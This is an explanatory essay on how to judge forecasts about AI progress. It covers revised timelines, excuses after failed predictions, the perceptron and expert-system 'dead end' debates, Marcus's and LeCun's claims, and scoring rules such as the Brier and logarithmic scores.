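In January 2026 she predicted that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be under 40 hours. By March she was guessing more than 100 hours. The year isn't over, so this too is a revised forecast rather than a measured outcome. But she had used a different method from the one she used in 2020, this time extending a recent trend, and she again later judged her forecast too low. When different methods err in the same direction, the cause may be the forecaster's caution rather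 than any one parameter.

*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* includes a less charitable explanation, that an institution will tend to get a report whose conclusion doesn't shock it. Errors in the same direction fit this explanation as well as they fit honest error. We can choose between the two by asking how much freedom the forecaster had. Cotra knew of only two papers that tried to measure algorithmic progress systematically, and both pointed to slow rates. That makes it less likely that she picked her number to suit her employer, although she did choose an even slower rate.

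The judge can also ask what it takes to repair the model of the technology after a failed prediction. The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos argued in 1970 that scientists rarely drop a theory because of one failed prediction. They keep its core and change an assumption around it, which is often reasonable. Lakatos judged a research programme by whether such changes lead to new predictions that come true. He called it progressive if they do, and degenerating if its defenders only explain away each failure after it happens.

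Uranus and Mercury show the difference. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. They calculated where that planet should be, and in 1846 an observer found Neptune close to that position. Mercury strayed too, and astronomers tried the same repair with a planet they named Vulcan. Nobody ever found Vulcan, and Einstein's theory later explained Mercury's orbit without it. The two repairs looked equally sensible when astronomers proposed them, so anyone judging this kind of defence has to wait until the new prediction has been tested.

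A repair rate added to LeCun's formula can be tested in the same way. The revised formula predicts that models will do best on long tasks where mistakes are easy to detect, as the software results suggest. A critic who instead dismisses the compiler because compilers are well understood, and the browser for some other reason, needs a new exception for each success. Optimists can do the same by blaming disappointing models first on bad data, then on a poor harness, then on users who ask the wrong questions. Their belief in steady progress then no longer predicts anything.

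The reasons someone gave at the time show which parts of a forecast they trusted. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra told readers that she had concentrated on the structure and that the particular estimates were "very much in flux". In the report itself, she admitted that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that she had spent her time on the wrong things. She had marked that number as weak in advance, so the "one bad number" defence was not invented afterwards. But the weakness she admitted should also have made her forecast less confident. Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research observed two years later that she had entered key quantities as single values instead of ranges, which made the final forecast too certain.

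### Excuses after a miss, and when they are fair

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected predictions from 284 political and economic experts over about two decades. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he describes seven defences that experts used when their predictions failed. Experts who had been wrong found these defences more convincing than experts who had been right did. But each defence can be legitimate, and the table gives an invented AI example of each.

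| Defence | Example | When it is fair |
|---|---|---|
| The conditions didn't hold | "I assumed that investment would continue" | The original statement included the condition |
| An outside shock interfered | "A war cut off the supply of chips" | The forecast didn't depend on foreseeing such shocks |
| It almost happened | "They cancelled the launch a week before" | Records from the time show how close it was |
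| Only the timing was off | "It will still happen" | The speaker gives a new date and explains the delay |
| Nobody can predict such things | "AI is too chaotic" | The speaker said so before the miss, and stops predicting |
| It was the right mistake | "Better to warn too early" | It defends the decision to warn, but not the forecast |
| The improbable happened | "I only said 80%" | The speaker gave the figure in advance, and similar forecasts are well calibrated |

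Aaronson was tempted to use the fifth defence and admit that he is no forecaster, but he added that he would then have to consistently refuse to make predictions, instead of letting people talk him into ones he would regret. He also says that once he saw the evidence for generative AI, during the pandemic, he changed his mind instead of looking for reasons to dismiss it. His defence of his old view deserves more trust because he no longer holds that view.

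"Only the timing was off" is the most common of these defences in arguments about AI, and the hardest to judge. It is usually worthless if the claim was only about a date. It is more convincing if the model of the technology also predicted intermediate steps that have since happened. Bio Anchors meets that standard reasonably well, since anyone can change the growth rate and calculate how far the date moves.

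Hinton used the same defence in 2025, when he told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. That defence is fair for image analysis, since the systems did improve, but the ten years he allowed himself have passed and he needs to give a new date. It doesn't cover his advice to stop training radiologists, because demand for them went up. A sceptic who says the collapse of the AI industry has only been delayed likewise needs to give a new date and point to some sign that the collapse has begun.

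## Judging the claim that an approach was always a dead end

Anyone who calls an approach a dead end makes a claim about every version of it that people could ever build, although they have usually built only a few. This makes the claim especially hard to judge. Often nobody has defined the goal, so critics and defenders can disagree about whether the approach reached it. The approach may also change so much under the same name that the version that finally works has little in common with the one critics rejected. And when critics win the argument, the approach usually loses its funding too, so its later lack of progress is weak evidence against it.

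Abandoned approaches can return. In his *Foreword* to a reissue of *Perceptrons*, Bottou (2017) recalls first reading the book in the late 1980s, during what he calls the second age of neural networks. People said the book had ended the first age. He writes that neural network research then died out again and came back two decades later under the name "deep learning".

### A proof about one unit

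The perceptron is an early neural network that Frank Rosenblatt developed in the late 1950s. It decides whether an input fits a pattern by adding up weighted evidence. The smallest version is a single threshold unit with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each either 0 or 1. It outputs 1 if

*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b* > 0

and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and the constant *b* after wrong answers.

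"Exclusive-or" is the function that equals 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1. A unit that computes it has to satisfy four conditions:

| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | Correct output | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | *b* ≤ 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | *w*₁ + *b* > 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | *w*₂ + *b* > 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* ≤ 0 |

Adding the two middle conditions gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b* > 0. Adding the first and the last gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b* ≤ 0. These can't both be true, so no weights work, and training can't find any.

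A single unit was always a dead end for computing exclusive-or, but three units are enough. The first outputs 1 if at least one input is 1 (*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 0.5 > 0), and the second outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1 (*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1.5 > 0). The third subtracts the second unit's output from the first's and outputs 1 if the difference is more than 0.5, which happens only when exactly one input is 1.

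### What Minsky and Papert proved, and what they guessed

In *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert (1969) of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied machines that are more capable than the usual story suggests. In that story, which Senator (2026) more or less repeats in *Implications for AI Research*, they ended research on perceptrons by showing that perceptrons couldn't compute exclusive-or. The machines they studied have a first stage of detectors, each of which examines part of a picture, followed by a weighted vote. If one detector may look at both inputs, exclusive-or is easy, because *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 2*x*₁*x*₂ is above zero exactly when one input is 1 and the other is 0.

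Their theorems concern how much of the picture the detectors have to cover. One is about connectedness, meaning whether a figure is all in one piece. A figure can be in two pieces that a small change at either its left or right end would join, while making both changes would still leave it in two pieces. If each detector covers only a small area, the two changes affect separate groups of detectors. Each change alone must push the total above the threshold, so together they push it higher still, and the machine wrongly classifies the broken figure as connected. This is the same contradiction as in the four inequalities. Avoiding it takes much larger detectors, and on a grid of 100 by 100 points some of them would have to cover many hundreds of points each.

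These proofs still hold, but they don't cover networks with several layers of adjustable weights. Minsky and Papert discussed machines with many layers in chapter 13, which is mostly interpretation, according to Liu's guide to the book. They knew that one could build a universal computer entirely from threshold units (Quotewise, *Have you considered perceptrons with many layers?*), so they can't have thought that such networks lacked power in principle. They doubted that the attractive features of the simple perceptron, including its learning theorem, would carry over. In the lines that follow, also on Quotewise, they gave their "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile" and said that researchers should find out whether it was right.

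O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls this the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology. The forecast was certainly wrong, because today's language models are networks with many layers, but it was a reasonable guess. Minsky and Papert labelled it an intuition and invited others to refute it. They also had evidence. By their account, perhaps a hundred groups had experimented with perceptrons, and the machines did well on very simple problems but got rapidly worse on harder ones, even when researchers made them bigger.

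Papert's later position is harder to defend. By the time of *One AI or Many?* (Papert, 1988), other researchers had trained a multilayer network to compute exclusive-or, though it took 2,232 training cycles. Papert correctly objected that all such demonstrations were tiny and that nobody had shown they would still work at a realistic size. But he also wrote that networks "scale very badly", which his theorems didn't establish for multilayer networks.

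### What others took the book to show

*Minsky and Papert’s Analysis*, a chapter of online course material, sets the mathematical results beside the conclusions that other researchers drew from them. Three of its comparisons are roughly these:

| True in 1969 | What people concluded |
|---|---|
| Parity (whether a number of points is odd) requires looking at all the points at once | Neural networks can't learn complex patterns |
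| Perceptrons with limited detectors can't recognise connectedness | Neural networks are useless for vision |
| Nobody knew an efficient way to train several layers | No such way exists |

The last line contains the most common mistake in dead-end claims, treating a problem that nobody has solved as one that nobody can solve.

Papert blames the habit in AI of looking for one mechanism that explains all intelligence. He argues that people in a field that wanted a verdict on whole types of machine were almost bound to read the book as proof that neural networks were bad at everything. But more than half of the book describes surprising things that perceptrons can do. Papert does admit to some hostility, and says that he and Minsky thought work on neural networks wasted money and effort.

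The sociologist Mikel Olazaran gives funding and institutions a larger role in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996). In the official history, Minsky and Papert showed that neural networks could make no progress, so researchers had to abandon them. Olazaran argues that this version became official because symbolic AI, a rival approach in which programs manipulate symbols by explicit rules, was gaining funds and authority. Researchers working on the problem had interpreted the same results differently, and they rewrote the history when neural networks revived in the late 1980s.

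In his doctoral thesis, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), he goes further and argues that one side's technical superiority results from how a controversy ends, so it can't be what ended it. That can't be true of the theorems, since the four inequalities contradict each other no matter who has the funding. It is more plausible for the step of extending the conclusion from single-layer networks to all neural networks. No proof supported that step, so something else must have persuaded people.

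The funding was certainly unequal. KubeDojo's *The Perceptron's Fall* cites Olazaran's interview evidence from Marvin Denicoff, an official at the US Office of Naval Research, that the office gave Rosenblatt much less money than ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, gave symbolic AI. After the book appeared, Rosenblatt lost some of his funding, and he died in an accident two years later. The slow progress of neural networks in the 1970s is therefore poor evidence that they couldn't have progressed.

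Nobody knows what neural network research would have achieved with more money. Papert thought the demonstrations of the 1980s needed so little computing power that researchers could easily have run them in 1970. A reader of *The Perceptron Controversy*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that building neural networks twenty years earlier would have required an unaffordable amount of silicon. Both could be right if Papert means the toy examples and the reader means networks big enough to be useful. In that case, equal funding might have produced the training methods earlier, but not today's systems.

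Whether the perceptron was a dead end therefore depends on what counts as a perceptron, and people who disagree about it often agree on all the mathematics. It was a dead end for connectedness and many other tasks if the word means one layer of adjustable weights on top of limited detectors, but not if it means any network of simple units that learns by adjusting its weights.

### Expert systems had their chance

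In the 1980s, expert systems attracted high hopes and the funding that neural networks had lacked. An expert system applies rules that engineers write based on what human specialists know. One called R1 configured minicomputers for their manufacturer, and another, MYCIN, diagnosed illnesses. Senator puts investment at around $1 billion in 1985 alone.

The systems were unreliable at the edge of their knowledge, couldn't learn and lacked common sense. Engineers had to write and update every rule, which was expensive. Some systems also solved the wrong problem. Diagnosis is a small part of a doctor's work, so a program that did it well saved little time. Similarly, programs that read scans didn't replace radiologists. All four leading specialist companies that Senator names have disappeared.

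Senator calls the path a dead end, but he means the emphasis on stand-alone systems. The techniques survived inside other products, and database makers such as Oracle built rule processing into their software. Senator also counts the paper titles containing the word "expert" at a conference on working applications. There were 8 of 21 in 1991 and 1 of 17 in 1995. We can't tell from such a count whether people dropped a technique or it became so ordinary that nobody puts it in a title.

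The case against stand-alone expert systems is stronger than the case against neural networks was in 1975, because rich companies tried hard to make them work. But the failure of about a decade of well-funded effort doesn't prove that the approach was always a dead end.

Senator expects and hopes that language models, like expert systems, will end up as one tool among many, although he doesn't rule out that larger models could reach general intelligence. His comparison is weakest on how the systems acquire knowledge. Expert systems stalled mainly because people had to write the knowledge by hand, whereas language models learn it from text, as he points out. The comparison is stronger on reliability, which neither technology has fully achieved.

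### Marcus's ladder and wall

The psychologist Gary Marcus has argued since 2012 that deep learning on its own won't lead to general intelligence. In the New Yorker that November, he called it a better ladder and added that "a better ladder doesn't necessarily get you to the moon", as quoted in his 2023 slides, *AI isn’t over yet nor yet in the right place*. He is right that progress towards a goal doesn't prove that the same method will reach it. But the analogy doesn't show whether deep learning can reach general intelligence, so his case depends on the specific limits he named.

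Marcus wrote that deep learning lacked ways to represent causes, was likely to have trouble with abstract ideas like "sibling" or "identical to", and had no obvious way of making logical inferences. The blogger pbokelly (2012) quoted the passage in *Is "Deep Learning" a Revolution in Artificial Intelligence?*.

In *Deep Learning* (2018), Marcus argued that the technique needed others to supplement it and that it "may well be approaching a wall", much as he had anticipated in 2012. His best-known article, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, appeared in Nautilus in 2022. By then he had been warning of a wall for a decade and had never said when deep learning would reach it.

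In the 2022 article, Marcus described a story that he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had given GPT-3 to continue. A thirsty person pours a little grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. In GPT-3's continuation, the person drinks it and is now dead. Marcus wrote that GPT-3 couldn't use information from basic web searches or reason about everyday events, that deep learning struggled with arithmetic, and that larger models were starting to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He also cited a 2021 contest at the computer game NetHack, in which a purely symbolic program beat the best deep learning entry by a score of 3 to 1. In his 2023 slides, he added that language models couldn't take in new knowledge without retraining.

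| Limit | Year named | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract ideas such as "identical to"; logical inference | 2012 | Passed for many practical purposes: AI agents that write a compiler have to keep track of which names refer to the same thing |
| Arithmetic and reasoning | 2022 | Largely passed on exam-style mathematics, less so on reliability |
| Using web searches | 2022 | Passed, with an added search tool |
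| Taking in new knowledge without retraining | 2023 | Remains for the model's fixed weights; products work around it with search and separate storage |
| Invented facts | 2022 | Habryka still found no robust solution when he graded Marcus's predictions for 2024 |
| Stupid errors | 2022 | Remains: leading systems in 2026 still failed at some seemingly simple tasks |

The second row is the hardest to reconcile with the article's title. Less than four months after the article appeared, the language model Minerva made its unexpectedly large gain on the MATH benchmark without using a calculator. GPT-4 followed in March 2023, and a reader of Marcus's newsletter objected that such a large advance a year after the article refuted its title.

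Marcus replies that people misread him, and told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling wouldn't lead to artificial general intelligence. In his 2024 review of his own claims, *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, he marked most "still true" and none wrong, and called the essay "right on the money". He conceded only that he would soften the title slightly. The 2022 essay partly supports him, because its main argument is about general, trustworthy AI, but in it he also suggested that deep learning might already be reaching diminishing returns. A judge should record both that the title was false as a claim about progress in the next year or two and that it is still open as a claim about general intelligence.

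Many of the claims he marked "still true" could hardly have turned out false. For example, "Current deep-learning systems frequently succumb to stupid errors" doesn't specify an error rate, so people can keep calling it true as long as they can find examples.

### LeCun's narrower claim

Yann LeCun also thinks that language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence, as the French magazine Alliancy reported in September 2026 in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*. His most specific argument is that mistakes accumulate as an answer gets longer. This has failed as a forecast of what the models could do, although they still have trouble with long tasks.

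Marcus and LeCun reject different things, though people often treat them as making the same prediction. LeCun helped create deep learning, and a reader of Marcus's newsletter quotes LeCun joking that AI isn't hitting a wall, and neither are cars with AI driving assistance. He objects to language models but has long backed other kinds of neural network, whereas Marcus objects to relying on any neural network alone.

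If a neural network that learned from video, with no symbolic parts, could do everything a person can in 2035, LeCun would have been right, and Marcus would have been wrong about deep learning alone. If a language model attached to a symbolic reasoning program reached that level instead, Marcus would have been right, and LeCun would have been wrong unless he had excluded such combinations from his claim in advance.

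### "That is no longer the approach I criticised"

Critics of language models can respond to most new successes by saying that systems with search, tools and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with a score as feedback) are no longer what they criticised. The technology has changed. Communications of the ACM's *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* describes an early ChatGPT that had no web search or database of facts, while the product now sold under that name can search. The response is fair if the critic's original text made the same distinction.

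Marcus did distinguish deep learning alone from systems that combine it with other methods. In 2012 he described the most powerful AI systems as complicated ensembles in which deep learning was only one element. In 2022 he recommended "hybrid AI, not deep learning alone", and counted the Go program AlphaGo as a hybrid because it combined neural networks with a symbolic search through possible moves. By that standard, a chatbot that runs a program to do arithmetic is also a hybrid, and its success doesn't count against him. An optimist can fairly answer that the model wrote the program itself, a skill it learned through deep learning.

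Reinforcement learning, by contrast, counts as deep learning in Marcus's sense. In the same article, he credits deep learning with mastering the video games Pong and Breakout, and the best-known program to do so learned by reinforcement learning. So when a model trained this way, such as o1, solves a problem by reasoning at length without tools, deep learning as he used the term has succeeded. He can still say that this isn't the scaling he attacked, which was the plan to feed ever more data to ever larger networks. That defends his claim about scaling but not his claim about deep learning alone, and he can't switch between the two to suit the evidence.

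His line could also become so loose that no result could prove him wrong. Marcus says that embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words inside a neural network, look remarkably like symbols. Every language model uses embeddings, so if they count as symbols, none was ever "deep learning alone". Marcus distinguishes between having symbols and processing them by algebra-like rules, and a judge should hold him to that distinction. The judge can then test the same model with and without its tools. If it succeeds only with them, the hybrid deserves the credit.

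The same boundary has to apply to Geoffrey Hinton, who also made a dead-end claim. According to Marcus, Hinton told European leaders that further investment in symbolic methods would be "a huge mistake", like investing in combustion engines in the era of electric cars. If a chatbot's calculator counts as symbolic when we judge Marcus's claim, it also counts as evidence that Hinton dismissed symbolic methods too soon.

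It is harder to tell which later models LeCun's claim covers, because he said that the problem of accumulating mistakes needed a major redesign but didn't say what would qualify as one. A model that has learned to check its work through reinforcement learning still produces one token at a time, so by his own description of the problem it seems to be the same approach.

### Writing a dead-end claim that can fail

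A critic can make such a claim testable by specifying a goal, what counts as the approach, and a date or a budget. "Human-level intelligence" and "genuine comprehension" are poor goals because people can keep disputing whether a system has reached them. Marcus came closer in 2022 with Rosey, the robot housekeeper from the cartoon *The Jetsons*, who can understand a wide range of requests and act on them safely. A testable version might be: "By the end of 2032, no robot controlled only by a language model will run an ordinary household for a month from spoken requests without causing more damage than a human housekeeper. Reinforcement learning is allowed, but separate planning programs are not."

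A critic who calls language models a dead end only needs to set a deadline, since companies are spending heavily on them. A deadline of 1985, set in 1969, would have been unfair to neural networks, because few people worked on them in between. When an approach is short of money, the critic should name a budget instead, such as "not even after another $10 billion of research". If nobody ever spends the money, the claim stays undecided.

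## Scoring a record with numbers

The simplest summary of a person's record is the hit rate, the share of their predictions that a judge decided came true, but it doesn't reflect how sure the person was. Someone who called an event 51% likely gets the same credit as someone who called it 99% likely if it happens, and the same blame if it doesn't. People who predict easy things, as Bryan Caplan did with his safe bets, also get higher hit rates.

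A scoring rule deals with the first problem. It is a formula that turns a stated probability and an outcome into a penalty, so lower scores are better.

### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

The Brier score, which began in weather forecasting, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A record's score is the average over all its predictions. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

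The logarithmic score is −ln(*r*), where *r* is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. If someone gives an event an 80% chance, the penalty is 0.22 if it happens and 1.61 if it doesn't.

Both rules reward honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability *p* but states *q*. She expects a penalty of (1 − *q*)² with probability *p* and *q*² otherwise, so her expected Brier score is

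*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

She can't change the last term, and the first is zero only if *q* = *p*, so she does best by stating what she believes. Her expected logarithmic penalty is −*p* ln *q* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*), which is also lowest when *q* = *p*. Statisticians call scoring rules with this property strictly proper.

Some natural-looking formulas fail this test. If the penalty were the absolute difference between the probability and the outcome, a forecaster who believed an event was 70% likely would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying so and only 0.30 for claiming to be certain. Under the hit rate, forecasters lose nothing by being honest, but they can also exaggerate without losing anything, because, as *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains, a score of this kind can't distinguish between two forecasts on the same side of its threshold.

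Suppose two people make the same five predictions and four come true. One person was 99% sure of each and the other 80% sure.

| | 99% sure | 80% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80% | 80% |
| Brier score | 0.196 | 0.160 |
| Mean logarithmic score | 0.93 | 0.50 |

The first person's Brier score is (4 × 0.01² + 0.99²) / 5, and almost all of it comes from the one miss. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) points out that if the predictions are independent, the sum of the logarithmic scores measures how likely the forecaster considered the whole set of outcomes. The first person gave these outcomes a probability of 0.99⁴ × 0.01, or about 1%, and the second gave them about 8%.

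The Brier score and the logarithmic score can rank the same forecasters differently. If nine of ten predictions come true, someone who was 99.9% sure of each gets a better Brier score than someone who was 65% sure (0.100 against 0.153), but a worse logarithmic score (0.69 against 0.49). Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. The judge therefore has to choose a rule before seeing the results. The logarithmic rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who is completely certain and wrong, which suits settings where false certainty is dangerous. The Brier score is more practical for public commentators, who often say "never" without meaning a probability of exactly zero.

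### Easy questions

Suppose the person who was 99% sure adds 95 predictions like "a large AI company will still have a website next month." She is 99% sure of each, and they all come true. Her Brier score falls from 0.196 to about 0.01, although nobody has learned anything more about her judgment.

Scores are therefore comparable only if people answered the same questions, or if the judge adjusts for their difficulty. One way to adjust is to subtract each penalty from the penalty of a simple reference forecast for the same question, then add up the differences. If the reference forecast gave 60% to each of the original five predictions, its total Brier penalty was 1.00. The 99% forecaster's total was 0.98, an improvement of 0.02, and the 80% forecaster's was 0.80, an improvement of 0.20. If the reference forecast also gave 99% to the 95 easy predictions, adding them changes neither improvement.

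Because of hindsight bias, the reference probabilities should come from before the outcome.

### Calibration, knowledge and baselines

A forecaster is well calibrated if about 80% of the things she calls 80% likely happen, and similarly for her other probabilities. But someone can be well calibrated without knowing much. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, and her Brier score is 0.21. Another forecaster says "90%" on a quarter of days and "10%" on the rest, and it rains on 90% of the first group and 10% of the second. He is also perfectly calibrated, but his score is better, at 0.09, because he can tell which days are more likely to be wet.

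Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012), in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, found that the forecasts in 14 published reports on international politics were fairly well calibrated, with an average gap of 0.11 between the stated probabilities and the actual frequencies. But the average probability was 74% for events that happened and 52% for events that didn't, so the forecasts did not separate the two very well.

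A baseline is a simple forecast to compare a record against, such as saying "30%" every day. A common measure of skill divides the forecaster's Brier score by the baseline's and subtracts the result from 1. For the second weather forecaster it is 1 − 0.09 / 0.21, or 57%. A negative figure would mean he did worse than the baseline.

For technology, the usual baselines are "nothing changes" and "the trend continues", and they can be hard to beat. In a 2022 tournament described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, individual experts and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in earlier contests) did no better than either baseline. The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A fair judge compares every forecaster with both baselines,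 because a sceptic will look good against "the trend continues" in a slow year and an optimist will look good against "nothing changes" in a fast one.

### How many predictions are enough?

If someone gets 10 out of 20 predictions right, the result is compatible with a true success rate of roughly 30% to 70% (a 95% interval), so they could be a poor forecaster or a fairly good one. The range is wider if many of the predictions depend on the same belief.

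Brier scores are also unreliable for small samples. Suppose the events in the five-prediction example really had an 80% chance each. All five would come true about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33), and when they did, the overconfident forecaster would get the better score. With 20 such predictions she would still score better about one time in five, and with 50, about one time in twenty. Most commentators have made fewer than 50 clear predictions that have come due, so small differences between their scores mean little.

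Measuring calibration takes even more data, because the judge has to check each level of confidence separately. Suppose a person says "99%" 50 times and is right every time. Her true accuracy at that level could still be only 95%, since someone with that accuracy would be right 50 times in a row about 8% of the time.

### What does "likely" mean?

Most public predictions don't include a number. In March 1951, American intelligence officials wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent recalls telling a State Department reader that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. The reader was startled because he and his colleagues had understood the odds to be much lower. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the sentence what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to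 80%.

Kent proposed a fixed vocabulary, in which "almost certain" meant about 93%, "probable" about 75%, "probably not" about 30% and "almost certainly not" about 7%. He wanted to keep "possible" for cases where nobody could estimate the odds. Some colleagues, whom he called the "poets", objected that this gave language a false precision.

Later surveys partly support both sides. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark asked 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officials to put numbers on phrases that express probability. They largely agreed that "likely" meant 60% to 80% and "almost certainly" 80% to 100%, but disagreed on "possibly", "could", "might" and "serious possibility". In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Wintle, Fraser and colleagues tested 924 members of the public, who on average read "likely" as about 74%. "Unlikely" averaged 22% or 29%, depending on whether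 people saw it alone or in a sentence. Answers varied more for "unlikely" than for "likely", so a sceptic who writes that something is "unlikely" may be harder to score than an optimist who writes "likely".

The meaning of "likely" also varies between fields. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, it officially means 66% to 90% at the European Food Safety Authority, 66% to 100% at the UN's climate panel and 60% to 90% in NATO. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less. One explanation is that even a 10% chance of an avalanche seems high to them. Someone who calls an AI disaster "likely" may be using the word the same way.

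### Supplying a number or declining to score

Lehner and colleagues developed a method for supplying the missing probabilities. Several people read the whole document and write down the probability they think its author meant for each event, ignoring their own beliefs. Other people, who haven't seen the document, decide whether each event happened. For the 201 events that all three regular readers scored, their agreement was 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But one reader's average was 71% and another's was 62%.

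It is better not to ask a speaker years later what probability they meant by a phrase like "a fair chance". Lehner and colleagues expect hindsight bias to make forecasters remember the phrase as meaning a high probability if the event happened and a low one if it didn't.

A quicker method is to look the words up in a table of averages from earlier studies, like the one in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026). Language models could also do the reading, but their own beliefs about a statement may distort the numbers they give to its wording. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites research in which this distortion was much greater in models than in people. A model's belief that AI will progress rapidly might therefore lead it to put different numbers on the same word when a sceptic and an optimist use it.

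Whichever method the judge uses, a range of probabilities is safer than a single number. *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* shows that no single-number score is strictly proper for forecasts given as a lower and an upper probability. But the judge can score the record several times, using different probabilities from the range, and see whether the verdict changes. Suppose ten predictions were described as "likely", and the judge takes that to mean 60% to 80%. If seven come true, the Brier score is 0.22 at either end of the range and 0.21 in the middle, so the choice hardly matters. If only four come true, the score is 0.28 at 60% and 0.40 at 80%. Both are worse than the 0.25 earned by always saying 50%, so the record is poor either way.

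Flat statements need the same treatment. Most of Wark's analysts put "will" between 90% and 100%, but a columnist may write "will" just because it reads better. It seems reasonable to score such statements at both 90% and 99%, as long as the judge treats "AI will never do this" as a 1% to 10% chance that it will.

It seems best not to score statements that use "could", "might" or "possibly", so the speaker gets no credit if the event happens and no blame if it doesn't. People disagree so much about what these words mean that any number a judge assigned to them would be mostly invented. The judge should report how many statements were left out, because a forecaster who says "could" about everything difficult may get an excellent score on the few easy predictions that remain.

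### Dates, quantities and open forecasts

A forecast of a date can be broken into yes-or-no questions, one for each year. Suppose somebody gives the following chances that a robot will pass a certain driving test, and a robot passes it in 2028.

| It will happen by the end of | Forecast | Did it? | Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 20% | No | 0.04 |
| 2027 | 50% | No | 0.25 |
| 2028 | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
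| 2029 | 100% | Yes | 0 |

The total penalty is 0.33. Someone who had predicted 2026 with certainty would get a penalty of 1 for 2026 and 1 for 2027. That total of 2 equals the number of years by which the prediction was wrong, so the method can compare people who give one date with people who assign probabilities to several. Statisticians call the general version, which uses every possible threshold, the continuous ranked probability score.

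The same method works for quantities, with thresholds such as "a score above 40%" and "a score above 50%". If a quantity tends to double, like the length of task AI systems can complete, each threshold can be twice the one before. Otherwise, a few misses at the largest values will dominate the total.

Breaking up a forecast also helps with predictions that haven't come due. In January 2027 a judge could score the first row of the table without waiting for the rest. But if somebody gave only a 70% chance of something happening between the start of 2021 and the end of 2030, the judge can't score anything until the event happens or the period ends. The judge could assume that the chance was the same every year, which implies about an 11% chance each year and a 51% chance by the end of 2026, but the speaker may have expected nothing before 2029.

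Predictions that something will happen by 2030 can succeed early but can't fail early, so scoring the successes before the deadline would bias the record in their favor. The judge should wait until the end of 2030 to score all of these predictions, including the early successes.

### From short questions to long ones

A good score is evidence of skill at the kind of question that produced it. Answering "What will the best score on this test be next June?" mostly requires knowing the recent trend and reading the rules closely. The answer to "Will AI transform the economy by 2050?" also depends on inventions, wars and laws that nobody has thought of yet. People who forecast the next few months also find out soon when they are wrong, while those who forecast decades ahead seldom get the chance to correct their methods.

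Forecasting over long periods also requires combining the risks from each year. If an event has a 1% chance each year, independently, its chance of happening at least once in a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, cite earlier findings that people underestimate how fast such risks add up, so a forecaster who is well calibrated about next year could still be badly wrong about the century.

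Tetlock and colleagues had rare evidence about long-term forecasts, because specialists and generalists had given them probabilities in 1988 and 1997 for events up to 25 years ahead. The specialists were better than the generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy fell faster with the length of the forecast on topics where specialists had no advantage even in the short term. So success on short-term questions seems to be some evidence of success on longer-term ones about the same topic. However, the samples were small, and the researchers deliberately chose subjects that change slowly, unlike AI.

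The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions that had been settled from the 2022 tournament with their estimates of various catastrophic risks by 2100, and found almost no correlation. The people who did best on the short-range questions disagree on those risks about as much as everyone else does, so siding with them can't settle the disagreement. Nobody yet knows whose estimates for 2100 are right, so short-range skill could still be useful for long-range questions.

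Vague questions make a record harder to score. A question passes what Tetlock and colleagues call the "clairvoyance test" if someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it means. "Will AI transform the economy?" fails, so the result will depend partly on how a later judge reads "transform". Even a precise forecast can become uncheckable if the agency that measured the relevant quantity stops doing so, as Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains.

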